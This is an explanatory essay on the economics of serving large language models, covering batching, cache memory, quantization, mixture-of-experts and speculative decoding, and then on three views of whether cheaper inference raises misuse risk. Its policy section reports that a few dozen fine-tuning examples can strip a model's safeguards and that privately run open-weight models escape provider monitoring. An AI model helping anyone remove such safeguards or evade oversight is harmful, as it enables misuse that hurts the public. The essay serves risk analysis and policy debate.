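# Cheaper AI inference: what it does to risk, and who benefits

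## How large models are served and what it costs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it once, at great expense. Running the trained model to produce answers, which engineers call inference, also costs money because it requires specialised chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for the research group Epoch, observed that total spending on inference had matched training costs and in some cases exceeded them. Serving systems, the software and hardware that run a trained model for many users at once, keep lowering the cost of each answer. Cheaper answers let more people use large models, including some who mean harm, but they also make it cheaper to watch for misuse. People disagree about which effect matters more and who ends up with the savings, and much of the disagreement depends on what exactly has become cheaper.

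Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. A model's parameters are the numbers set during training. To produce a token, the chip combines the text so far with these parameters, layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then uses these probabilities to pick one.

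Some developers publish a model's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. These are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama 3 and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on machines it controls and sells access, as OpenAI and Google do with their leading models. Outsiders can work out what an open-weight model costs to serve because its size and design are public, but for a closed model they usually know only what the developer charges.

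### Why memory speed sets the cost

A model answers in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass, and the chip can work on all the tokens in parallel because they are already available. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it.

The chip keeps the parameters in a block of fast memory and must carry them to its arithmetic units for every pass. Prefill spreads one such trip over hundreds or thousands of tokens. A decoding step makes the same trip and yields a single token per user. The sums for that token take far less time than the trip, so the arithmetic units mostly stand idle, which is why Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, call this phase memory-bound. In the simplest case, with short texts and one chip, Erdil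 gives the time for a decoding step as the larger of two quantities:

time per step = max (bytes of parameters ÷ memory speed, 2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up 70 GB. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, reads about 3.35 TB a second and rents for roughly $2 an hour. Generating each token requires reading all 70 GB, which takes 21 milliseconds, so a single user gets about 48 tokens a second. At that speed the chip produces about 172,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of about $11.60 per million.

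If 64 people use the chip at once, a single read of the model's weights from memory serves them all, which engineers call batching. Each step must also read the users' stored intermediate results, 10 GB in this example, so it takes 24 milliseconds. Every user still gets 42 tokens a second, and the cost falls to about $0.21 per million tokens.

| Users in the batch | Memory read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for all users | Cost per million tokens |
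|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 GB | 48 | 48 | $11.60 |
| 8 | 71 GB | 47 | 376 | $1.48 |
| 64 | 80 GB | 42 | 2,680 | $0.21 |

That is a 56-fold saving with the same model on the same chip, and users barely notice. An operator with few customers therefore pays far more per token than one with many.

Batching more users together lowers the cost per user only until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters from memory. In Erdil's formula, this happens when the number of users equals bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory speed), or about 300 for the H100. Adding users beyond that point slows everyone down.

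The example understates the operator's costs because it assumes that the chip is always in use and always reads memory at its rated speed. Erdil estimates that memory delivers about 75% of that speed in practice, which alone raises the figure from 21 cents to 28. A fuller version of the same cost model also accounts for delays when chips exchange results and for customers' willingness to pay extra for speed. Its estimate is $0.37 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, running on seven chips and serving 109 users at 99 tokens a second each.

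The cost also depends on GPU rent. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that its index of one-year H100 contract prices rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. That increase would have raised the cost in the 64-user example from 18 cents to 24, with no change in the model or the software.

### What the cache takes up

The extra 10 GB in the example hold the key-value cache. When a model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The layer needs these again for every later token, so the chip stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them at each step.

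The cache is large. A model built like Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token, at two bytes a number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

Ten gigabytes therefore hold about 30,500 tokens. With 64 users, each gets about 475 tokens, or around 350 words for prompt and answer together. Keeping the arithmetic units busy would take 300 users, which would leave each with about 100 tokens. So in practice the chip runs out of memory long before its arithmetic units are fully used, and much of the engineering of the past few years has gone into the cache.

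An operator can add memory by using more chips. Eight H100s hold 640 GB, and one copy of the model leaves 570 GB free, enough for about 27,000 tokens for each of the 64 users. If the users fill that space, though, a million tokens cost about $1.66, eight times as much as before, because eight chips now serve the same 64 users.

Batching does not reduce the cost per token of reading the cache, because users share the model's parameters but each has their own cache. Erdil calculates this cost for Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 GB of cache for each new token for each user. At $2 an hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens.

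### Keeping the batch full

Requests arrive at irregular times and need answers of very different lengths. Suppose a server starts four requests together, three of which need 100 tokens and one 1,000. If it waits for the whole group to finish, it runs 1,000 decoding steps with four slots each and uses only 1,300 of the 4,000 slots. Continuous batching avoids this waste by removing finished requests after every step and letting waiting ones in, so a new request waits for one step instead of a whole group. *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026), a paper on spreading decoding over many chips, traces the method to Orca, a 2022 system by Yu and colleagues. The method is now standard, and vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, uses it by default.

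vLLM itself grew out of the next improvement. Early serving programs kept each user's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. Since nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, they reserved enough for the longest answer allowed, say 2,048 tokens, and most of it stayed empty. Kwon and colleagues measured the result: only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in existing systems held any token data. On the chip in the example this would have cut the 475 tokens per user to somewhere between 100 and 180.

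Their remedy, PagedAttention, borrows from the way operating systems manage a computer's memory:

1. The server divides cache memory into small blocks of equal size, each with room for a fixed number of tokens.
2. A request gets one block at a time, as its text grows, from anywhere in memory.
3. A table records which blocks belong to which request, and in what order.
4. When the request ends, its blocks go back to the common pool.

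Wasted space shrinks to the unfilled end of each request's last block. The freed space let vLLM handle two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems at the same delay.

Blocks also make it easy for requests to share cached results. Many prompts begin with the same text, because a company puts the same instructions before every customer's question and a chat resends its whole history at each turn. *SGLang* (2023) introduced a way to reuse the results for this text automatically. Its server keeps the caches of finished requests in a search tree, finds the longest stored beginning that matches a new prompt, and runs prefill only on the rest. The match must be exact from the first token, as *Mirage* (2026) explains, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Changing one word at the top of a prompt therefore makes the stored results after it unusable.

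The saving is largest for agents, programs in which a model works through a long job by calling tools and reading the results. An agent might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and add 2,000 after each of its 50 calls to the model. Over the whole job it would submit 3.45 million input tokens, but only 118,000 of them would be new, so reusing the prompt would avoid almost 97% of the prefill.

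*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of serving hardware and software, found that agent work dominates production traffic and that the benchmark's recorded coding sessions reuse more than 95% of the cache. Operators have therefore moved old caches out of the chips' scarce memory into ordinary memory and onto disks. DeepSeek's engineers guarantee in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the main part of a cached prompt stays on disk for at least 72 hours. *RTP-LLM* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese retailer Alibaba's serving system, which has over 100 million users. It reports that sending each request to a machine that had already cached its beginning more than tripled cache reuse and let the company cut the number of prefill machines by 75%.

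### Moving fewer bytes

Because reading memory limits speed, an operator can also reduce how much data the chip has to read. Quantization does this by storing each number in fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so small groups of numbers usually share a scale factor that stretches those values over the range the group needs. DeepSeek stores most of its newest cache this way, in groups of 16 numbers that share one 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. The chip restores approximations of the original numbers just before it uses them.

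At 4 bits the model in the worked example takes up 35 GB instead of 70. The operator can take the benefit as speed: with the same 10 GB of cache, the cost drops from 21 cents to about 12. Or the operator can fill the freed space with cache and give each of the 64 users about 2,100 tokens instead of 475. Erdil's fuller model, applied to Llama 3 70B, gives these figures:

| Bits per parameter | Chips | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
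|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 7 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 122 | $0.23 |

Rounding loses information, but developers now limit the damage by simulating the rounding during training so that the model adapts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses this method at 4 bits for most of the model's parameters. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss of quality from the 4-bit cache in the model's successor.

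Another saving comes from using only part of the model for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, so it needs about a thirtieth of the arithmetic of a conventional model the same size.

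Memory reads fall by less, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If a model uses one expert in *s* and *b* users share the batch, the chips must read on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b* of the experts, assuming the router spreads tokens evenly and at random. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash picks 6 experts out of 384, so *s* is 64. One user's token requires reading under 2% of the experts, but a batch of 64 users requires 63% and a batch of 300 requires 99%. A busy operator therefore reads nearly the whole model at every step, but spreads that reading over hundreds of users. Someone who runs the model alone reads only a small part of it for each token but still has to keep all of it in memory.

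The cache has shrunk even faster than the parameters. Kwon and colleagues' example from 2023, a model with 13 billion parameters, needed 800 KB of cache per token. Llama 3 70B is five times as large but needs less than half as much cache per token, because groups of its attention heads (the units that look back over earlier text) share keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 890 bytes per token. The model's engineers achieved this by letting layers reuse each other's caches and storing the numbers in 4 bits. The figure excludes a small extra store for the most recent 128 tokens, which does not grow with the text. At 890 bytes per token, the 10 GB in the worked example would hold about 175,000 tokens for each of 64 users.

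Only some of these savings come from serving efficiency in the strict sense. An operator can add continuous batching, paged memory and simple quantization to a model someone else has trained, but the developer has to build in mixture-of-experts layers and shared caches before training starts. Customers see both kinds of saving as a single lower price, so it is hard to tell later how much each contributed to a price fall.

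### Separate machines for prefill and decoding

Prefill speed depends mainly on arithmetic and decoding speed on memory, and the two interfere with each other on a shared chip. A prompt of 10,000 tokens keeps an H100 busy for about a second with the 70-billion-parameter model. If the same chip is decoding for 64 other people, each of them waits that second and misses about 42 tokens. Splitting the prompt into chunks and processing them between decoding steps reduces the disruption but doesn't eliminate it.

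Large operators increasingly run prefill and decoding on separate groups of machines. The prefill group sends each finished cache over the network to the decoding group. For the 10,000-token prompt, the cache is 3.3 GB, which takes less than a tenth of a second to send on a fast data-centre network. Operators can then choose the best batch size for each group. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), one request is enough to keep a prefill chip well occupied, while a decoding chip needs tens to hundreds.

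*DistServe* (2024), an early system of this type, cut the cost of serving a query by a factor of up to 7.4. That figure applies to operators who promise their users a maximum delay. The advantage is presumably smaller where users will tolerate an occasional pause. Alibaba and DeepSeek both use systems of this type. DeepSeek also designed V4.1-Flash around the split between prefill and decoding. Most prompt tokens pass through only the lower half of the network, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decoding.

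### Speculative decoding

All the methods so far produce one token per user in each pass through the large model, while speculative decoding produces several. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes how a small, fast model drafts a run of tokens, which the large model then checks. Checking is much like prefill, because the tokens are already there and the large model can compute its probabilities for all of them in one pass.

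1. The small model guesses the next *g* tokens, one after another.
2. The large model computes, in a single pass, its own probabilities at each of those positions.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts a guess for certain if the large model gives it at least the probability that the small one did. Otherwise it accepts the guess with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities.
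4. At the first rejection it throws away the remaining guesses and draws a replacement token from the probability that the small model had failed to cover. If it has accepted every guess, the large model's pass supplies one further token for free.

The rule in step 3 makes the output follow the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose only two words are possible, and the small model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. The software keeps a guess of "cat" half the time, so "cat" comes out in 30% of cases. It always keeps "dog", which accounts for 40% of cases, and replaces every rejected "cat" with "dog", which adds 30% and brings "dog" to 70%. In live systems, small rounding differences between runs can still change the wording.

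If each guess has the same chance *a* of acceptance, a pass gives one token for certain, a second with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*², and so on. The sum is

expected tokens per pass = (1 − *a*^(*g*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *g* = 4, the expected number of tokens is 3.36. The small model also takes time to run. If each of its passes takes a fraction *c* of the time of a large-model pass, the actual speedup is the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + *gc*. With *c* = 0.05, the speedup is 2.8.

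Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the method inside vLLM in *Speculative Decoding*, and their results show how much *c* matters. An 8-billion-parameter model accepted 81% of its helper's guesses and a 70-billion-parameter model accepted 75%, yet the smaller model sped up less. Its helper took an estimated 37.5% of the main model's time per pass, compared with 12.5% for the larger model's helper. With three guesses per pass, as in their tests, the formula predicts a speed-up of about 1.4 times for the smaller model and 2.0 times for the larger.

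Rejected guesses waste arithmetic. At *a* = 0.8 and *g* = 4, the large model does about 49% more arithmetic per token than it would without guessing. On a lightly loaded chip this adds no time, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. On a full chip it takes capacity from other users. Measurements mostly support this, though the size of the effect varies. Liu and colleagues found that the speed-up for an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the batch grew from 1 to 128. *AgentSpec* (2026), which used a model of the same size as a coding agent, reports a speed-up of more than 2.5 times for a single request but a slowdown once the batch limit exceeded 32. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports that the smallest Llama model gained more in large batches than in small ones, while a model with 400 billion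 parameters behaved as expected. Text length is one likely reason for these differences, because cache reads for long texts keep the chip waiting on memory even when the batch is large.

Newer versions of speculative decoding adapt to the load. Many replace the separate small model with a few extra layers added to the large model and trained to make the guesses. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version DeepSeek uses in its public service. It estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted, and when the machines are busy it submits only the promising ones for checking. At the same total output per machine, individual users of V4-Flash got their text 60% to 85% faster than with DeepSeek's previous form of speculative decoding, which was already an improvement on plain decoding.

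Speculative decoding can make inference faster without making it much cheaper. In Erdil's model, the operator chooses the most attractive mix of speed and price. For Llama 3 70B, adding speculative decoding raises the chosen speed from 69 tokens a second to 95, while the cost per million tokens barely changes, from $0.52 to $0.51. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the speed doubles and the cost rises from $6.54 to $7.33. The operator could have used the gain to lower the cost instead, but in Erdil's model customers value the speed more.

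### Four measures of cost

"AI is getting cheaper" can mean at least four things. One is that the seller's cost has fallen, which is what an operator spends on chips, electricity, staff, and idle machine time to produce tokens. The 21 cents in the worked example is a seller's cost that includes only rent.

Price per token is what a buyer pays for a million tokens, whatever the quality of the model. Sellers usually charge more for output than for input, for the reasons above. Erdil estimates that decoding uses about 17% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and prefill probably 50% or more, so input should cost about a third as much as output. That ratio matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024. Several firms sell access to the same open-weight models, and competition keeps prices close to cost. For two Llama 3 models, the markup over chip rent appeared to be less than a factor of two. A closed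 model faces no such competition, so its price can stay high while the cost of serving it falls.

Price at fixed performance is the lowest price of achieving a given benchmark score on a given date. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue for such a measure because many record scores have come from models that cost more to run, so scores alone distort the picture of progress per dollar. They compare the cost of running whole benchmarks, which is stricter than comparing price lists because it includes the cost of any extra tokens a model needs to reach the same score.

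Cost per task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used to finish a piece of work, including failed attempts. It determines whether a given use is worth the money for a business or a criminal.

An invented example shows how far the four measures can diverge. In spring, a provider charges $2 per million tokens for model A, which costs it $0.50 per million to run. A is the cheapest model that scores 60 on a certain test, and running the test takes 10 million tokens. A software firm uses A to fix bugs, at 5,000 tokens per bug. By autumn, the provider has replaced A with B, which reasons at length before answering, scores 80 and uses 20,000 tokens per bug. More efficient serving has cut the provider's cost to $0.40 per million tokens, but B is popular and its price is $3. A competitor has also released a small model that scores 60, needs 16 million tokens for the test and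 sells for $0.50 per million tokens.

| Measure | Spring | Autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost, per million tokens | $0.50 | $0.40 | down 20% |
| Price per token, per million | $2.00 | $3.00 | up 50% |
| Price at fixed performance, one test run at a score of 60 | $20.00 | $8.00 | down 60% |
| Cost per task, one bug | $0.01 | $0.06 | up sixfold |

The firm's bill rose sixfold in a year, even though the seller's cost fell and the old level of performance became much cheaper. The firm could go back to paying about a cent or less per bug by switching to the small model, if a score of 60 is still good enough for its bugs.

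## Three views of what cheaper inference does to risk

Cheaper inference helps software firms fix bugs, but it also helps attackers find bugs to exploit and hospitals keep those attackers out. Some writers on AI risk expect it to make large models less dangerous, some expect it to make them more dangerous, and others think the cost of running a model matters little either way. Most of these writers discuss falling AI costs in general or the spread of capabilities, rather than inference alone, so each argument below combines reasons from several people, some of whom would reject its conclusion.

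### Risk falls

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed first solving alignment (getting AI systems to do what people really want) and then making superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated". He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, because more of the world can then help to build defences. Both have a commercial interest in this conclusion because OpenAI sells AI.

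Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes a more conditional position in *d/acc*. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that give no extra power to central authorities. He thinks spreading AI without this emphasis on defence would leave a constant risk of catastrophe.

Other writers believe that nobody can stop the spread of advanced AI for long. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who gets advanced AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* and wants society to prepare for dangerous capabilities before they become common.

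Put together, their reasons support this argument:

1. Providers and testers use models to check other models, so cheaper inference buys more checking for the same money.
2. Hospitals, schools and small firms are poorly defended, and cheaper inference brings strong defensive tools within their budgets.
3. Dangerous capabilities appear first in a few leading models, which gives defenders time to prepare before the capabilities spread.
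4. Concentrated control over AI is itself dangerous, and cheap access disperses it.
5. Therefore cheaper inference lowers the total risk, provided that defenders use the time and the tools.

Screening traffic to AI models has become cheaper. According to *Exstill* (2026), an early version of the classifiers that screen traffic to Anthropic's Claude models added 23.7% to the computing needed for inference, and a later version added about 1%. Cheaper inference also helps testers, because a model's results depend on how much computing they let it use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that tests with small computing budgets show what poorly funded misusers could do, and tests with large ones show what rich actors could do. Testing across the whole range is expensive, and lower prices let testers cover more of it.

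Cheaper inference lowers the cost of answers as well as the cost of checking them. If an answer costs a cent and its check a tenth of a cent, halving both still leaves the provider paying 10% extra, and a competitor who skips the check still saves that 10%. A public institute with a fixed budget does gain, because it can run twice as many tests, but its results also go out of date faster. If a model needs $10,000 of inference to break into a certain system, a tenfold fall in cost lets the same model do it for $1,000. Testers would therefore have to use budgets well above what attackers can afford at the time.

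The best evidence on defensive tools comes from earlier software, which the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discussed in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026). Programs that automatically search for security flaws have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders paid for much of their development and have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids.

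They also identify the main difficulty, which is that an attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital has to buy it, fit it into its routines and fix the flaws it finds. They propose public funding and planning, which they expect to cost less than enforcing a ban on dangerous models. That seems right, but it implies that lower prices alone don't protect anyone. The proposal also won't work everywhere. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even giving defenders a better model cannot make up for it.

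Defenders also need time, and writers disagree about how much they have. Toner calls the gap between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an adaptation buffer. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most. Few hospitals could overhaul their security in that time. Cheaper inference makes better defences more affordable, but it presumably also leaves even less time to install them, because a capability spreads once more people can afford to run it.

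Toner replies that governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities and delaying open releases. She rejects indefinite restriction because a fixed level of AI capability takes fewer resources to reach each year. If a bomb likewise needed less uranium each year, and less enriched uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a plot of land, since soil contains traces of it. She does not promise that adaptation will succeed, and she is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years.

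Buterin thinks the strongest objection to his own programme is the shortage of time. Critics told him that if superintelligence is only about six years away, good defences will take too long to build, so governments must also slow down the dangerous work. He would start with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would equip industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week, so that the world could cut its computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. More efficient inference would weaken this measure, because after a 90% cut, a tenfold gain in efficiency would let the remaining chips produce as much text as all of them did before.

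The claim about power has the widest support among these writers, though their reasons differ. Buterin argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid spreads through the air. *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, by Leicht, argues that when the best answers come only from a few giant clusters, a government that wants to watch or restrict people has only a few places to control. Cheap inference would make that control harder.

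Cheaper inference may do little to spread access to AI or control over it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on three benchmarks has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as prices per token fell. They warn that access to the best models may narrow to rich users. When people get cheap access through a provider, the provider still controls it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI chips. The others can buy cheap answers from abroad, but they then depend on foreign companies and send them their data.

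A defender of the optimistic view can reply that open-weight models let a country or a small firm run its own system. Gomes values them for this reason, but he acknowledges that people can also strip out their safeguards and run them unsupervised. The pessimistic view starts from this possibility.

### Risk rises

Felix Choussat made the most detailed case for worry in *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, a LessWrong essay from November 2025. He compares AI with cryptography. Until the 1970s, serious work on codes needed special machines or mainframe computers costing millions of dollars. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 for each of its code-breaking machines, about $1 million in today's money. Few besides governments could afford this, and agencies such as the US National Security Agency controlled the field.

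Academic researchers then developed RSA, an encryption method, and published it in the late 1970s. Consumers' computers were too slow to use it until the early 1990s, and the delay almost bankrupted the company that sold it. Once computing was cheap, encryption spread through ordinary software, and by about 2000 governments had lost control of it. Choussat considers this a fortunate outcome because encryption mainly protects people. He argues that if cheap computing had helped code-breakers more than code-makers, the same loss of control would have been a disaster for banks, governments and private citizens. He does not expect the same luck with AI, because it has both protective and destructive uses.

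Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite lesson from the same history. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They see the episode as an example of the harm done by restricting a useful technology out of fear. The two historical accounts are compatible, since the court rulings would have changed little if nobody had owned a computer that could run the software.

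Most of Choussat's cost argument concerns training. He starts from an estimate that a model trained with 10^35 arithmetic operations, roughly ten billion times the scale of GPT-4, could write scientific papers that experts could not tell from human ones. Such a model could advise someone trying to make biological weapons. If a dollar buys about three times as much effective training each year, with a slowdown around 2040, a leading company could afford the training run by the early 2030s, and the run would cost a few million dollars by the end of that decade. Choussat treats 10^35 as an upper bound because better learning methods would need far fewer operations.

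He also argues that cheaper training raises the risk of theft, because it lets more companies build dangerous models, including start-ups with weak security. Once a model file is stolen, nobody can undo the theft. He expects leading companies to find each dangerous capability first, which gives governments time to act. He thinks lasting control would require enforcement against everyone else who tried to build such models.

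Applying this to inference requires three further assumptions. Someone outside the developer's control must already have the weights, through open release or theft, the cost of running the model must be what holds that person back, and the savings must reach people who run models privately. The comparison with cryptography supports the second assumption better than Choussat's training figures do, because RSA's design was public from the start and people lacked only the machines to run it. Similarly, Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights are worth less if each answer needs a lot of computing, which implies that cheaper inference would make them worth more.

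With these additions, the argument about inference runs as follows:

1. Some people would use a strong model to do serious harm, but at present they cannot afford enough inference.
2. The cost of using any fixed level of capability keeps falling, even if the newest models cost more.
3. Once people can afford to run such a model privately, no provider can refuse their requests or close their accounts.
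4. Existing controls apply to training and to large clusters, so they miss private use.
5. Defences will not be ready everywhere, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.
6. Therefore cheaper inference raises the risk.

Leicht makes the best case that high prices hold misusers back. Writing just after OpenAI's first reasoning models had made top answers expensive, he welcomed the change for the short term. Extortionists and similar groups would gladly use a cheap tool but would seldom pay for large AI infrastructure, so expensive inference leaves them with a few big services that have the means and the motive to stop them. Those services may still be guarded when their prices fall, but Leicht expects costs to drop far enough that people no longer need them. He also fears that lawmakers will exempt open-weight models while the danger seems remote and then fail to correct the law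 in time.

The savings may not reach private users. Batching, which cut the cost from $11.60 to 21 cents per million tokens in the worked example, needs many customers, which a person hiding from providers doesn't have. But quantization and smaller caches help even someone working alone. Misusers can also buy from the firms that compete to host open-weight models at close to cost, if those firms don't monitor their customers closely.

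Private use is already easy with smaller models. Gomes describes free programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio, that run quantized models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. He cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Yet he doubts that restricting open models would help much. Other researchers broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, because the company let customers train it further. Restriction may also drive ordinary users to unmonitored channels, whereas cheap, monitored services would retain many of them.

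These are good reasons to offer cheap monitored access, but they do not fully answer the worry. A provider can stop offering further training or ban a customer, but nobody can impose these limits on someone who has downloaded the model. Gomes concedes that people determined to avoid oversight would stay outside the monitored services, and the worry is mostly about them.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared legal thresholds based on computing power and found that they all base duties on training, and none on inference. The European Union, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) traces such rules to the assumption, which he calls "Big Compute", that dangerous AI needs huge, visible clusters. Small, hidden and open-weight models do not fit this assumption.

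Rules don't have to target computing, though. Buterin prefers liability, which can fall on the user who causes the harm as well as on companies, however little computing the user needed. Liability deters people who have something to lose, but he admits that some users will be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. The pessimistic argument is about such users.

The final worry, about a single successful attack, motivates the strictest policy proposals. Toner examines one by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and build in technical safeguards. She accepts that AI could make massive attacks much easier, that some groups will try them and that society cannot yet reliably prevent them. She disputes only that blocking access is the right response. Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried because the internet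 survived its early worms and viruses, though they recall a time when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Society might not recover from an engineered epidemic as easily as it did from those attacks.

### Serving cost decides little

The third view appears more often as a reason within someone else's argument than as a position of its own. Its parts come from people who disagree about much else:

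1. Running a model on a small scale is already cheap, and a few answers may be enough to cause harm.
2. Access depends on who holds the weights and on what providers permit.
3. Turning an answer into an attack takes skill, equipment and materials that a model does not supply.
4. Leading developers enjoy the same savings as everyone else and use them to stay ahead.
5. Therefore changes in serving cost have little effect on risk in either direction.

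Elizabeth Seger and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that running a trained model a few times takes far less computing than training it, and that an attacker may need only one critical flaw to disrupt a power grid or a water system. Even at the highest price in the worked example, $11.60 per million tokens, a 50-page set of instructions (about 33,000 tokens) costs 38 cents, so further price cuts will make no difference to someone who wants that document.

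Other attacks consist mostly of repeated attempts. Suppose finding one usable flaw takes 2,000 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in all. This costs $11,600 for someone with a chip to themselves and $210 on a full server. Many more people can risk $210 than $11,600. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale use needs a lot of computing, so their argument covers only harms that depend on a few answers. It leaves open how many harms are of that kind.

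Whatever inference costs, a developer can refuse dangerous requests if it keeps its model's weights private, and loses that power if it publishes them. The decision to publish therefore looks far more important for access than a fall in serving costs. However, Leicht observes that weights are of little use to a country without the computing power to run them, so high running costs can keep even a published model from being widely used. That cost is a serious obstacle for a country that wants to serve its whole population, but much less of one for a small group, because eight H100s rent for $16 an hour at $2 per chip.

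Kapoor and Narayanan stress the work that remains after a model has given its answer. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and skills that people learn through practice. Governments can act on each of these, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whatever happens to the price of AI. Choussat offers Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, as a counterexample. It had money and equipment, but it grew its anthrax from a harmless vaccine strain. He thinks the sect lacked expert advice, which a strong model could provide.

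The case shows that advice can be what a group lacks, but not that advice would have been enough, since a group that picks the wrong strain may make other mistakes in the lab. Such advice takes few tokens, so if models make these attacks possible, they already do so at today's prices. Computer crime has almost no physical obstacles of this sort, since the model's output can itself be the weapon.

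The idea that leaders stay ahead comes from Heim and Pilz. Greater efficiency lets more people reach a given capability, but it also lets those with the most computing power reach new ones. Leaders therefore encounter each danger first and may be able to build defences with better models than the attackers have. Like Choussat's model, theirs is about training, but they add that large investors could use their budgets to run more copies of an AI model or run them faster, which applies directly to inference.

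A lead does not help against every danger. Toner points out that a novice who wants to make smallpox in a garage needs a certain fixed level of help, not the best model in the world. Once that level is cheap, how far ahead the leaders are makes no difference to the novice. Heim and Pilz largely agree. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread even while leaders keep their position, and they see the lead mainly as a source of warning and time. Their work therefore supports only part of the third view, since it implies that falling costs can raise the risk of misuse without changing the ranking of companies.

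### Questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

1. **How fast has a fixed level of performance become cheaper to use, and how much of the fall comes from serving?** If most of it comes from better small models, newer chips or price competition, serving systems deserve little of the credit or the blame.

2. **Do the savings reach people who run models privately?** The useful comparison is between the cost of a strong model for one user on owned or rented chips and the price that a busy provider charges. A wide gap would weaken the pessimistic case.

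3. **Which harms need a lot of inference?** Experiments that give an attacking model small and large budgets can show this. If extra spending barely improves the attacks, price matters little. If success climbs steadily with spending, each price fall puts more attacks within reach.

4. **Do attackers or defenders put cheap models to use sooner?** Controlled tests can compare abilities, but records of real attacks and of how long organisations take to repair known flaws are better evidence of who moves first.

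5. **How long do dangerous capabilities stay with the leading developers?** A gap of two years would give defenders a chance to prepare, while a gap of three months would give them very little.

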